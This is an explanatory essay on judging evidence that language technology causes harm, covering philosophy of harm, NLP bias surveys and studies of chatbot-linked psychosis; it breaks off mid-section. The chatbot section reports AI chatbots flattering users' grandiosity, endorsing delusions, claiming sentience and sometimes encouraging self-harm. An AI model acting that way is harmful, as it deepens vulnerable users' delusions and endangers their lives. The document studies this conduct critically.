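# What counts as evidence that language technology has caused harm

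## What a claim of harm asserts, and three ways to judge it

Language technology is software that reads, sorts, translates or writes human language. A typical claim against it is "This chatbot harms its users," and people make similar claims about hiring tools, translation systems and the detectors that schools use to catch machine-written essays. Two people can agree about everything such a system has done and still disagree about whether it has caused harm, because the claim leaves so much unspecified.

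The claim that a chatbot has harmed its users leaves open who the victims are. A chatbot with ten million users might damage all of them slightly, or a dozen of them badly while the rest do well. The claim also leaves open which of a user's interests were damaged, and a user might sleep less but earn more. To call someone harmed is usually to say that they are worse off than in some other situation, called the baseline. Here the baseline might be life without the chatbot, life with a safer chatbot, or asking strangers on a forum instead, and philosophers dispute how to choose it. Finally, the claim mentions the chatbot but not the others who may have been involved, such as the firm that trained the model, another firm that built it into an app, or the user who clicked past a warning. A researcher would know how to test a fuller accusation, such as "The company's translation app gave 40 patients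 the wrong insulin dose, and six of them went to hospital who would otherwise have stayed at home."

### Harm and wrong

In *Harm and Self-Interest*, the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg treats harm as a setback to a person's interests. A person has an interest in something when they stand to gain or lose by how it turns out. Some interests, which Feinberg calls welfare interests, are in the means to almost any life, such as health and enough money. Others are in long-range goals, such as raising a family or finishing a book. Wanting something badly does not by itself create an interest in it. A football fan who has placed no bet may long for a win, but a loss would disappoint the fan without harming them. Similarly, an irritating answer from a chatbot may annoy a user without harming them.

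A person can also be harmed without feeling hurt. In *Taming the Beast*, a review of Feinberg's 1984 book *Harm to Others*, Henberg picks out the case of someone whose reputation suffers without their ever finding out. Their interest in their reputation has still been set back. Large numbers of complaints therefore don't establish harm, and users may have been harmed even if they say in a survey that they are satisfied.

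Harm in this sense does not require anyone to be at fault. Feinberg grants that an earthquake or a plague can cause enormous harm, although lawyers usually reserve the word for cases where a person has invaded someone's interest. A wrong is a breach of what one person owes another, whether or not it leaves anyone worse off. Feinberg distinguished the two but argued that the criminal law should address only setbacks that are also wrongs, which may be one reason later writers conflate them.

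*Algorithmic Harms and Algorithmic Wrongs* (Diberardino, Baleshta and Stark, 2024) gives one example of harm without wrong and one of wrong without harm. In the first, a company has to cut staff, and an automated system justifiably selects a certain employee. Losing the job may harm the employee a great deal, but the company has not wronged them. In the second, a qualified applicant applies to two companies, and Company A's algorithm rejects the application because the applicant belongs to a legally protected group. The applicant, who disliked Company A all along, gladly accepts an offer from Company B, so Company A has wronged the applicant without harming them.

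Diberardino and colleagues object that most research on algorithms never defines harm, and that even writers who borrow Feinberg's definition drop the distinction between harm and wrong that came with it. Some define harm as a wrongful setback to interests. Diberardino and colleagues think this leads writers to overlook harms that involve no wrong, as well as wrongs that involve no harm. For example, a false alarm from a cancer-screening program that doctors used properly wrongs nobody, but the patient may still need help. And when a system both harms and wrongs someone, a writer who mentions only the harm understates the case, because a person who has been wronged usually has a claim on somebody, and harm alone doesn't automatically give them one.

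Some of Diberardino and colleagues' argument is less convincing than the rest. One of their examples is a commercial program that a large American hospital system used to assign extra care. The program treated the cost of a patient's past care as a measure of how ill the patient was, and so favoured white patients over Black patients. Diberardino and colleagues say that it also wronged the white patients, because they too were part of an unjust system. But it is hard to see what anyone owed the white patients and failed to give them. They also quote Feinberg's view that "there are few wrongs that are not to some extent harms", which suggests that cases like the job applicant with a better offer are rare.

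The distinction is still useful because harm and wrong call for different evidence. Diberardino and colleagues borrow the example of someone who cuts a finger while cooking. A doctor can establish the injury by looking at the finger. If it happened in a dangerously run workplace kitchen, the employer may well have wronged the cook, but someone would have to inspect the kitchen to find out.

### Consequences, rights and justice

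Whether a system has harmed people is a separate question from whether it is a bad system or its makers are to blame. Moral philosophers have answered the second question in broadly three ways, and an investigator needs different facts to apply each one.

A consequentialist judges a system by how well or badly people fare because of it. The best-known version is utilitarianism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* gives its classic test, under which an act is right only if no other act open to the agent would have produced a greater total of good minus bad for everyone. An act that benefits most people can still fail this test, because a few people can lose more than a great many gain. A chatbot that does more good than bad also fails if its makers could have released one that did better. Rule-consequentialists, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism*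 (2003) explains, choose rules by the goodness of their consequences and use those rules to decide which acts are wrong. They would ask whether a rule such as "test the product on every group you sell it to" does good when companies generally follow it. If it does, they would fault a company that broke the rule even if nobody suffered on that occasion.

The standard objection to consequentialism is a story called Transplant. Five patients will each die without a new organ. A sixth person, in hospital for routine tests, matches all five, and a surgeon could secretly kill that person to save the others. Five lives outweigh one, so the classic test seems to require the killing, which most people find abominable. Some utilitarians accept the result and say that intuitions formed in ordinary life are no guide to such a strange case. Others revise their list of what counts as bad, so that a killing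 is worse than a death, or false belief is bad in itself even when it causes no pain. Either way, before finding fault, a consequentialist needs to know what everyone the system touched gained and lost, including people who never complained, and needs a fair estimate of what the alternatives would have brought.

People who start from rights object to adding up harms and benefits at all. They think each person may demand certain things, such as truthful treatment or a say in what others do with their words, and that a benefit to somebody else doesn't cancel the demand. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin compared rights to trumps in a card game. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rights describes the duties behind them as directed, meaning that they are owed to someone in particular. A rich person who gives nothing to charity may do wrong without wronging anyone in particular,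 but someone who breaks a promise wrongs the person they made it to, and owes that person an apology and perhaps compensation. Philosophers disagree about what rights are for. Will theorists think a right gives its holder control over another's duty, so that the holder can waive it, while interest theorists think a right protects something that is good for the holder. Interest theory more easily explains how infants can have rights, since infants can't choose to waive a duty.

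A few philosophers hold that at least one right trumps every other consideration. *Two Conceptions of Rights* (Brink, 2024) describes a more modest conception, on which rights are weighty reasons that often decide a question but can be outweighed by other reasons. This conception allows for exceptions in emergencies, but anyone who adopts it has to say when a right gives way.

The hardest problem for rights theorists is risk. Almost anything a company does with a widely used product will eventually injure somebody, so a flat ban on injuring people would ban the product. The usual reply is that conduct is impermissible only when it causes serious harm through a failure of due care. The legal scholar Barbara Fried (2015) doubts that anyone has produced a coherent rule of this sort for risky conduct that isn't a form of aggregation, meaning adding up gains and losses across people. For example,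 a company could always test for another month, and it is hard to say when it has tested enough without weighing the losses from another month's delay against the injuries it would prevent. Fried admits that this claim needs more defence than one article can give. Her objection seems weakest where no risk is in question, as when a company lies to its users. In such a case, one person's experience can be enough evidence, and the investigator needs to know what the company promised, what it knew, what it told people, and whether they gave informed consent, meaning that they properly understood what they were agreeing to.

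A sixth-century summary of Roman law defines justice as "the constant and perpetual will to render to each his due", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice* treats that as the best candidate for a core definition. Corrective justice concerns two parties. If Bill steals Alice's computer, he must give it back, however rich she is. Distributive justice concerns how someone divides something among everyone with a claim to it. Both require an agent. Being born with a cleft lip isn't an injustice, but denying a child surgery that could repair it may well be. Some theorists also describe structural injustice, which many people produce together through their ordinary conduct.

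The most discussed principle of distribution is John Rawls's difference principle, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Distributive Justice*. It permits inequalities of income and wealth only if they work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. Rawls meant it for a society's basic institutions, so applying it to one company's product is a stretch, but the underlying question of how the worst-off people fare under an arrangement still applies reasonably well. Elizabeth Anderson and others think the debate about distribution focuses too much on goods. They argue that people owe one another equal respect and the conditions for equal social standing, and a system could deny people these without taking any money from them.

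The libertarian Robert Nozick argued that whether a distribution is just depends on how people came to hold what they hold, not on the shape of the distribution. By this argument, a gap between groups in the results of software is not in itself a fault, since it might have arisen from choices that everyone was entitled to make. Someone who judges by shares therefore needs both the results broken down by group and the history behind them: where the groups stood beforehand, who made the choices that produced the gap, and what it would have taken to choose otherwise.

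### One assistant, 100,000 small gains and 20 large losses

The three ways to judge a claim of harm can lead to very different conclusions, as this invented case shows. A company releases an assistant that fills in official forms. It saves 100,000 people an hour each. Twenty others, all speakers of one dialect, use a verb form that the assistant converts into the wrong date. They lose payments and spend months on appeals, and their losses are equal to 3,000 hours each, about a year and a half of full-time work.

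The gains come to 100,000 hours and the losses to 20 × 3,000 = 60,000, for a net gain of 40,000 hours. A consequentialist who simply adds up hours will conclude that releasing the assistant was better than releasing nothing. Overlooking 14 victims would be enough to reverse that conclusion, because 34 victims would bring the losses to 102,000 hours. Victims are easy to overlook, since a random survey of 1,000 users would miss all 20 known victims about four times in five.

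The consequentialist also has to ask what else the company could have done. The total gain of 40,000 hours averages 24 minutes for each of the 100,000 people. Any version of the assistant that spared the dialect speakers and saved everyone else more than 24 minutes would therefore have been better, and by the classic test the company ought to have released it. Hours may also be the wrong unit. Many people would barely notice an hour saved, while losing a year and a half can ruin a household's finances. Some consequentialists, known as prioritarians, give extra weight to people who are badly off. If an hour lost by the 20 counts for more than one and two-thirds times as much as an hour saved by the others, the total turns negative. So the consequentialist will want better data on rare, heavy losses, on the alternatives, and on what the hours meant to the people who gained or lost them.

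A defender of rights can conclude very little from the 40,000 hours. Suppose the company's engineers had seen the wrong dates in testing, and the company still advertised that the assistant worked for every speaker of the language. Then the company deceived and wronged the 20, and would have done so even if there had been only one. Suppose instead that nobody could reasonably have foreseen the error, and that the company had plainly told users to check every date before sending a form. The losses are still 60,000 hours, but it is no longer clear that anyone has been denied what they could demand. The company's test records and advertising would help show which case occurred. Fried's problem also arises here. Twenty victims among 100,020 users is about one in 5,000, and if the company did know of a risk that size, a rights theorist has to say whether taking it was careless without just comparing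 totals.

Someone concerned with justice will first notice that all 20 losers speak the same dialect. The contractualist philosopher T. M. Scanlon offers one test. A principle is acceptable only if nobody could reasonably reject it, and each person's reasons for rejecting it must be weighed against everyone else's. This test may allow a policy that greatly benefits many people and leaves a few slightly worse off. Here, though, each winner has one hour at stake and each loser has 3,000 hours. The losers' objection looks strong, although Scanlon does give numbers some weight and there are 100,000 winners.

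The 60,000 hours lost come to 36 minutes for each person who gained, so in principle those people could compensate for the whole loss and still be 24 minutes ahead. If nobody arranges this, the defence that the assistant helped people on the whole seems rather weak. Before calling the result unjust, one would want to know how many speakers of the dialect used the assistant, whether they were already worse off than other users, and how much it would have cost to make the assistant handle their verbs. If 40 speakers used it, half of them lost badly, but if 20,000 did, the share was one in a thousand. The dialect's speakers as a group come out behind unless at least 60,000 of the people who saved an hour also speak it.

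### From an output to a loss

So far we have taken the 20 losses as given. In practice somebody has to establish them, and much of the disagreement about language technology comes from people offering evidence of one thing as if it were evidence of another. Suppose 1,000 speakers of the dialect used the assistant and 400 of them got a wrong date. Of these, 370 noticed and corrected it, and the other 30 sent off the form with the wrong date. Officials caught ten of the mistakes, and the remaining 20 people lost their payments.

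A researcher who types dialect sentences into the assistant can discover that it produces wrong dates, and perhaps that it does so 40 per cent of the time. This evidence about output is easy to collect and other people can repeat the test, but only the researcher has seen the output. Finding out how many real users saw a wrong date requires records of use, which the company usually holds. Finding out how many of them then did or believed something different requires watching what they did next, or comparing them with similar people who saw a correct date. Finding out who ended up worse off requires following people up and estimating how they would have fared otherwise. Anyone who reads the 40 per cent as a count of victims would report 400 instead of 20.

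A test can also understate harm. If an official uses the assistant to summarise incoming forms, the applicant never sees the output and can't correct it, and many people could lose their payments because of an output that looked trivial in a test. So "people met it" has to include people who act on an output when the harm falls on someone else.

A test score that stands in for an unmeasured loss is a proxy measure. Proxies are often the best measures available, and they are best judged by how well they capture what they are meant to capture, which researchers call construct validity. The 40 per cent error rate has good construct validity as a measure of how the assistant handles dialect verbs, but poor validity as a measure of lost payments.

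How much of this chain a critic has to show depends on the kind of fault they allege. A consequentialist who says the assistant did damage normally has to follow the chain to its end and show that people are worse off. A rights theorist may be able to stop sooner, since a company that has lied to its users has wronged them whether or not they acted on the lie.

### How researchers came to count harms

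Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) sort harms into two kinds. Allocative harm is the loss of a job, loan, service or other good because of a system's decision, as with the 20 lost payments. Representational harm comes from portraying a group as inferior, stereotyping it or leaving it out, as when a search engine returns demeaning results for a group's name. People disagree about whether a demeaning depiction is harmful in itself or only through what it leads others to do.

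*Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) surveyed the field using these terms, which it took from earlier work by Barocas, Kate Crawford and others. Its definition of allocative harm includes the word "unfairly", so an effect counts as a harm only if it is also a wrong. Diberardino and colleagues object to defining harm this way. It is safer to leave the word out and argue about fairness separately.

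Concern about the social effects of NLP is older than the survey. Dirk Hovy and Shannon Spruit published an early paper in 2016, which Blodgett and colleagues count among the surveys and frameworks that gave several reasons for concern at once. By 2020 there was a large literature on "bias", and Blodgett and colleagues wanted to know what the word meant in it. They searched the field's main archive for papers with the keywords "bias" or "fairness" that had appeared before May 2020, excluded those that used the words in a purely technical sense, followed citations in both directions, and checked the leading conferences by hand. That left 146 papers, all on written text. For each paper, they recorded the harm stated as its motive separately from the harm its technique measured or tried to reduce. A paper could count in more than one category.

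| Concern | Papers giving it as a motive | Papers with a technique for it |
|---|---|---|
| Allocative harm | 30 | 4 |
| Stereotyping | 50 | 58 |
| Other representational harm | 52 | 43 |
| Questionable correlations between a system's behaviour and a group's language | 47 | 42 |
| Vague or unstated | 23 | 0 |
| Surveys and frameworks | 20 | 20 |

In the top row, thirty papers appealed to the loss of jobs, loans and the like, but only four proposed any way to measure or reduce such losses. Blodgett and colleagues found that 16 per cent of the papers named both an immediate representational harm, such as a stereotype, and a more distant allocative one, typically that the stereotype would get into software for filtering résumés. Many of these papers used the distant harm to justify studying the stereotype without measuring that harm. They gave evidence of an output but not that it led to the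 distant harm, though it may well have done so in some cases.

The survey also found that a third of the papers gave no apparent moral reason for concern, often treating bias as a matter of poor performance, and that authors used the same label for very different findings. "Racial bias" might mean that a system's internal representations of African American names were closer to unpleasant words than those of European American names, or that a toxicity detector scored tweets with features of African American English as more offensive than other tweets. The first finding concerns text about people rather than text they wrote, as in the second, and the people affected might suffer in quite different ways.

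Blodgett and colleagues asked researchers to say which system behaviours are harmful, in what ways, to whom and why. That request is still useful, but the counts in their survey are out of date because its cut-off was two and a half years before ChatGPT came out. More of the surveyed papers dealt with word embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a program represents words, than with any other subject, and only 17 dealt with programs that generate text or hold a conversation.

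By then attention had begun to shift from harms that researchers had found to harms they expected. A risk is a chance of harm, and the same system can look different before and after the outcome is known. Before the form-filling assistant goes on sale, a user who doesn't know that the flaw is linked to dialect faces a one-in-5,000 chance of losing 3,000 hours. That is an average loss of 36 minutes against a gain of about an hour, which looks like a reasonable bet. Once it is known that the flaw affects only the 1,000 speakers of the dialect, their chance is one in 50 and their average loss is 60 hours, which makes the assistant a terrible bet for them. Afterwards, 20 of them have lost 3,000 hours each and the other 980 have lost nothing.

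Consequentialists disagree about which of these standpoints matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of Alice, who buys a runaway teenager a bus ticket home. The bus crashes and kills the teenager. Alice acted wrongly if actions are judged by their actual consequences, though nobody would blame her, and she acted well if they are judged by their foreseeable ones. Conversely, a company that releases a risky product and gets lucky has caused no harm but may still have done something wrong.

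*Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, by Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021), most of whom worked at the AI company DeepMind, is the best-known early list of such risks. It describes 21 risks in six areas: discrimination, exclusion and toxic language; leaks of private or dangerous information; misinformation; malicious use; harms that come from talking to a humanlike program; and effects on jobs, access and the environment. It marks each risk as "observed" if it had already occurred, or "anticipated" if further work was needed to establish that it occurs in the real world. This distinction is useful, but later users of such lists don't always preserve it. A risk can be marked "observed" even if nobody knows how many people have suffered or how badly. The short dialogues that illustrate the risks are all fictitious.

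Weidinger and colleagues finished their work in the summer of 2021 and said it would need updating. They left out the working conditions of people who label training data, and dangers from capabilities they thought were several years away. They also left out the benefits of language models, which they said a full ethical evaluation would have to weigh. A consequentialist judging language models in 2021 would therefore have found only the harms in their list, and the list did not quantify them.

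## Chatbots, psychosis and suicide: did the system cause the harm?

Since about 2024, journalists and doctors have described people who talked to a chatbot for weeks or months and came to believe that they had made a historic discovery, or that the chatbot was conscious and loved them. Some ended up in hospital. A few killed themselves, one of them after allegedly killing his mother. Newspapers call this "AI psychosis", which is a loose label and not a diagnosis. Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality, usually through delusions (false beliefs that contrary evidence doesn't shift), hallucinations or disordered thinking.

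Nobody doubts that these people suffered a setback to their interests, but people dispute whether a chatbot caused it. Research on that question has barely begun. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) searched five databases for work on how chatbots might damage mental health. Of the 119 articles it included, seven dealt with psychosis.

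### Case reports and chat logs

Doctors' reports on single patients are the weakest evidence, mainly because other possible causes were usually present. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) describes a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe that she could communicate with her dead brother. Her chatbot encouraged the belief and told her she wasn't crazy. She was also short of sleep and taking prescribed stimulants, either of which can bring on psychotic symptoms. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot over three months, some of which suggested that she had supernatural powers. She arrived at hospital with a mild fever after a week of insomnia and confusion.

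Sometimes the illness came before the heavy chatbot use. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who began spending most evenings with a chatbot only after doctors had diagnosed psychosis and started treatment. Reports like this can suggest how a chatbot might feed a delusion but, as the literature review *The Parallel Consultation* points out, they cannot establish that it did.

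*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) draws on much more evidence. The researchers collected the chatbot conversations of 19 people who said, or whose families said, that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. The logs contained 391,562 messages, most of them exchanged with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers used a language model to tag the messages with 28 labels, such as "user expresses suicidal thoughts". On a sample of 560 messages, the model's labels matched the majority judgement of human annotators 77.9 per cent of the time.

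The chatbot told users that they or their ideas had grand significance in 37.5 per cent of its messages, and presented itself as sentient in 21.2 per cent. Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4 per cent of these cases, and encouraged or assisted self-harm in 9.9 per cent. One of the 19 users died by suicide while exchanging messages with the chatbot.

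These findings can't show how common such conversations are, because many participants came from a support group for people who say that AI has harmed them emotionally, and the researchers left out logs with no sign of delusion. They also had no comparison group, so a reader can't tell whether the chatbot flattered these users more than it flatters the millions who stay well. The order of the messages is weak evidence that user and chatbot reinforce each other. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it within the next three messages, but in these cases the user had expressed it first.

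### Hospital records

To find out how often doctors see such cases, a team at Aarhus University in Denmark searched a whole health service's notes on nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and likely misspellings. They found these words in the notes of 126 patients. For 38 patients, the notes suggested that a chatbot might have made them worse, most often by feeding delusions. For 32, the notes described uses that might have helped, such as company for someone lonely. In Aarhus University's *New research*, the team's leader, Søren Dinesen Østergaard, calls the 38 "the tip of the iceberg", because the researchers could find only cases that staff had written down. He is probably right, but the notes would also miss patients whom chatbots had helped.

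Østergaard accepts that the study doesn't show a causal link, but still urges people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder to be cautious with chatbots. These positions are consistent because advice to be careful does a patient fairly little harm if it is wrong, so it needs less proof than a claim that a chatbot caused harm.

Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, ran a similar search at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. They started from 215,712 people who had received mental health care, picked out those with a psychotic disorder whose notes from December 2022 to April 2026 mentioned AI, and read the notes. Seventy-three patients remained. Seventeen had used AI for harmless purposes, such as looking up recipes, and 28 had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use. The raters judged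 that a chatbot had made the psychosis worse in the other 28, who were 0.013 per cent of the people who had received care.

Of those 28 patients, 17 were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of the 17 patients whose chatbot use was innocuous. This is weak evidence that chatbots cause psychosis in healthy people, because 25 of the 28 had a history of psychiatric medication and 16 had already spent time in a psychiatric hospital. The raters judged that the chatbot had set off symptoms in only three previously healthy people and had amplified symptoms in 18. First-episode patients may also be overrepresented because doctors meeting a patient for the first time ask more about recent habits and write more down. Most of the cases, 24 of the 28, date from after May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model with a record of flattering its users. But that period makes up more than half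 of the study, and many more people were using chatbots by then.

Bergson and colleagues write that their 0.013 per cent "converges" with a figure from OpenAI. In October 2025 the company estimated that 0.07 per cent of users active in a given week show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. The two figures measure different things. OpenAI's is a share of the people using its product in one week, and it includes people whether or not the chatbot harmed them. Some were ill before they used ChatGPT, and some may not have been ill at all. Vanderbilt's is a share of psychiatric patients over more than three years, many of whom may never have used a chatbot. It includes only those whose doctors recorded chatbot use in notes from which raters concluded that the chatbot had made things worse. Either figure could double without the other changing. The 38 Danish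 patients make up 0.07 per cent of the patients in that study, but the match with OpenAI's figure is a coincidence.

Records are also poor evidence of whether the illness or the heavy chatbot use came first. People who are becoming psychotic often sleep badly, withdraw from friends and fix on a single idea, and a chatbot is available at 3 a.m. to discuss that idea for as long as they like. Buck and Maheux, in *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, surveyed 952 Americans aged 18 to 25. Those who scored high on a questionnaire about early signs of psychosis were no more likely than the others to have tried generative AI. But among those who had tried it, 22 per cent of the high scorers used it several times a day, compared with 10 per cent of the low scorers. The survey questioned people only once, so illness could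 be driving heavy use, heavy use could be driving illness, or loneliness could be driving both. Olisaeloka and colleagues consider it equally plausible that an existing vulnerability leads to intensive use, which then makes the condition worse.

### Trials of chatbot use

A randomized trial avoids this problem by assigning people to groups by chance. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues from MIT and OpenAI randomly assigned 981 people to nine ways of using ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over four weeks. Participants typed, or spoke to a neutral or an expressive voice, and they discussed personal topics, impersonal ones or whatever they liked. On average, they became slightly less lonely and socialized slightly less. Because every group used a chatbot, either change could have come from something other than chatbot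 use, such as the time of year.

In a study by Fang and colleagues, people who spent longer with ChatGPT each day finished the month lonelier and more dependent on it, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. The paper's heading for this result, "Daily AI chatbot usage impacts loneliness and socialization with real people", is too strong, because the researchers randomly assigned how participants talked to ChatGPT but let them choose for how long. Someone having a bad month might well have talked more.

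Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, assigned 183 participants to spend ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with Replika, a companion chatbot, or playing word games as a control. They found no significant overall effect on social health or relationships. Participants who saw the chatbot as more humanlike reported larger effects on their relationships, but the measure didn't distinguish good effects from bad ones.

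In at least one randomized trial, cited by Moore and colleagues, American adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders had significantly milder symptoms after using a chatbot than those on a waiting list. This is a weak comparison, because people on a waiting list get no attention and know it, and Østergaard says the trials so far don't impress him. Still, the trial is randomized evidence that a chatbot can improve mental health, and no trial has shown that a chatbot can cause psychosis.

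Trials like these could hardly have shown that chatbots cause psychosis or suicide. If a month of chatbot use set off psychosis in one person in 10,000, a trial with 981 participants would have no cases about nine times in ten. Participants also used chatbots for only five or ten minutes a day, far less than the users in the chat logs, some of whom exchanged tens of thousands of messages within months. And no ethics board would let researchers assign vulnerable people to talk all night with a flattering chatbot. The trials are the best-designed studies on the subject, and their results are fairly reassuring about light use over a few weeks, but they provide almost no evidence about psychosis or suicide.

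### Better off without the chatbot?

On the counterfactual comparative account of harm, the most common view among philosophers, saying that a chatbot harmed someone means that they would have been better off without it. Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, states the account in terms of possible worlds: an event harms a person overall if that person is better off in the closest world where the event doesn't happen.

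Suppose a patient, Daniel, has a psychotic episode in March after months of late-night conversations with a chatbot, and that without the chatbot he would have had the episode in September. If six more healthy months would have let him finish his degree, the chatbot harmed him by whatever those months were worth, but not by the full harm of a psychotic episode, which he would have suffered anyway. Philosophers call this hastening, and the counterfactual account handles it well. It has to, because everyone dies eventually, so anything that causes a death only makes it happen sooner.

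Now suppose the other trigger was much closer. On the night the chatbot finally convinced Daniel that he was a prophet, he had been planning to take a drug that would have made him just as ill by morning, but he forgot because he was deep in conversation. He would have been no better off without the chatbot, so the counterfactual account implies that it did him no harm, which is hard to believe. This problem is called preemption, where one cause produces a result before another cause can produce the same one. In an example from the philosopher Ben Bradley, Batman drops dead of a heart attack a moment before a flaming cannonball hits his body.

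Bradley thought such cases refuted the counterfactual account. He found none of its rivals any better and concluded in 2012 that the notion of harm is "a Frankensteinian jumble" which moral theory should replace with better-behaved notions. In Daniel's case, one could avoid the word "harm" and report that the chatbot set off the episode and that the drug would have done the same by morning. A consequentialist would lose very little by doing this. Lawyers would find it harder, because they have to give the word a meaning when legislation uses it. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) counted more than 25 uses of "harm" or "harmful" in the proposal for the European Union's AI Act.

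Two philosophers have defended the counterfactual account against Bradley. Justin Klocksiem argues that our judgments about harm depend on how close the better alternative was, mainly to answer the charge that the account confuses harming people with failing to benefit them. Hanna thinks Klocksiem is broadly right but gives too much weight to intuition. He says people are readier to call an act harmful if they already think it wrong, though a boulder that falls on you harms you as much as one that somebody pushed. Our certainty that the chatbot harmed Daniel may likewise come partly from our opinion of the company that made it. On preemption, Hanna distinguishes overall harm from harm in some respect. The chatbot could have harmed Daniel in one respect without leaving him worse off overall. That reply seems sensible, but Hanna still needs to explain why the chatbot is to blame for the harm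 in that respect and the drug Daniel never took is not.

A temporal account, which compares Daniel with his earlier self, would avoid the problem but can give the wrong answer in other cases. On this account, something harmed Daniel because he was well in January and ill in March, whatever else would have happened to him. Relatives tend to reason this way when they say that someone was fine until they started using the chatbot. But a patient who is already deteriorating will be worse in March than in January even if a chatbot has slowed the decline. The comparison can also miss harm when a chatbot stalls a patient's recovery, because the patient may be no worse than before.

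Non-comparative accounts define harm without a baseline. For Seana Shiffrin, to be harmed is roughly to be in a condition that sets your life or experience against your will, and psychosis surely qualifies. Elizabeth Harman lists harms, including pain, disease and death. Shiffrin also objects that the counterfactual account can't explain why our reasons not to harm people seem stronger than our reasons to benefit them. Hanna replies that a theory of harm can rely on the rest of moral theory to help explain this.

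The non-comparative view gives the intuitive answer about Daniel, but it has trouble with people who lose a great deal and are still doing well. If someone steals half of your lottery winnings, you are not in a bad condition, yet the thief has arguably harmed you. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) gives this example and adds that such accounts never say what it takes for an act to cause the bad condition. An investigator who adopted Shiffrin's view would still have to show that the chatbot caused the psychosis.

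### Two formal definitions

Computer scientists have tried to make these ideas precise enough for a machine to use. Richens and colleagues turn the counterfactual account into a formula. Let a be what the agent did, x the circumstances and y the outcome. Let ā be a default action chosen for comparison, and let U measure how good things are for the person affected. The harm is then

h = Σ P(y* | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)}

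The sum runs over every outcome y* that might have followed the default action, and P is the probability of that outcome given what actually happened. The sum averages how much better each outcome would have been for the person, weighted by probability, and counts an outcome as zero if it would have been no better.

Suppose a year of Daniel's life is worth 100 if he stays well and 40 if he has an episode, and that without the chatbot he would have had a 30 per cent chance of an episode that year. Compared with no chatbot, the harm is 0.7 × 60 = 42. Compared with a more cautious chatbot, with which he would have had a 50 per cent chance of an episode, the harm is 0.5 × 60 = 30.

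Researchers can partly test how a more cautious chatbot would have behaved. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) took 589 stretches of conversation from 18 users who had experienced delusions, and had newer models write the chatbot's replies. Of the original replies they scored, 86.2 per cent showed delusional content, such as endorsing a delusion or claiming to be sentient, compared with 15.6 per cent for GPT-5.4. That comparison exaggerates the improvement, because the researchers had deliberately picked out bad stretches. GPT-4o had written most of the original replies, but when they ran it again on the same conversations, its rate was only 50.3 per cent. That is still a large gap of about 35 points between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4. But each test ends after one reply, so it can't show whether the user would have calmed down or looked for a more agreeable chatbot.

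The formula also detects harm to individuals that an average effect can hide. Richens and colleagues imagine a disease that kills half of the people who get no treatment. One drug cures 60 per cent of patients and does nothing for the rest. Another cures 80 per cent and kills the other 20. Either way, 80 per cent of patients survive. The first drug harms nobody, but half of the people killed by the second, or 10 per cent of all patients, would have lived without it. Similarly, a chatbot that helped many users and made a few psychotic could have the same average effect as one that helped fewer people and hurt nobody. The Replika trial found no overall effect, which is compatible with either.

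Beckers and colleagues compare the outcome with a default level of well-being, d, instead of a default action. On their definition, doing x harms a person if two conditions hold. First, the outcome o leaves the person below the default (u(o) < d). Second, doing x rather than some alternative x′ caused o rather than some better outcome o′. To test for causation, we replace x with x′, keep some of the other facts as they actually were, and check whether o′ follows. In Daniel's case, one of those facts is that the drug did not make him ill. If we keep that fact and remove the chatbot, he stays well, so the chatbot caused his illness. Since he is now below ordinary health, it also harmed him. A harm is "strict" only if the alternative would not in reality have turned out even worse. If the drug would have killed Daniel, the chatbot harmed him but did not strictly harm him.

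The two definitions disagree when someone does the normal thing and it ends badly. Beckers and colleagues give the example of a doctor who prescribes a medicine to a patient, who then has a rare and terrible allergic reaction. If the default is the action of following the guidelines, the doctor took it, so there is no shortfall and no harm. If the default is the patient's previous health, there is a large shortfall and so a large harm. A similar problem would arise if "release a typical chatbot" were the default action, because no company could then harm anybody by releasing one.

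They also disagree about how to handle preemption. Richens and colleagues leave certain causal paths out of the calculation. Here, they would leave out the path by which the chatbot kept Daniel from taking the drug. Beckers and colleagues object that this lets whoever builds the model choose the paths that give the answer they want. Richens and colleagues think the flexibility is necessary because people judge cases with the same causal structure differently. For example, a thief who steals one dollar from a man, and so prevents a worse thief from taking two, seems to have harmed him, but someone who shoots a captive to spare him death by torture does not seem to have harmed the captive.

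The definition with a default level of well-being seems better for deciding whether a chatbot harmed a particular patient, because a company shouldn't be able to escape a finding of harm by pointing to what its competitors do. The Richens formula gives an amount of harm, so it is more useful for comparing designs. Both require someone to choose a default, and medical evidence about Daniel can't settle that choice.

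### From "chatbots can" to "this chatbot did"

The general claim that chatbots can cause psychosis is true if some people fall ill who would have stayed well without them. It could be true even if Daniel's chatbot had nothing to do with his illness. Epidemiologists connect the general claim to individual cases with a quantity called the excess fraction.

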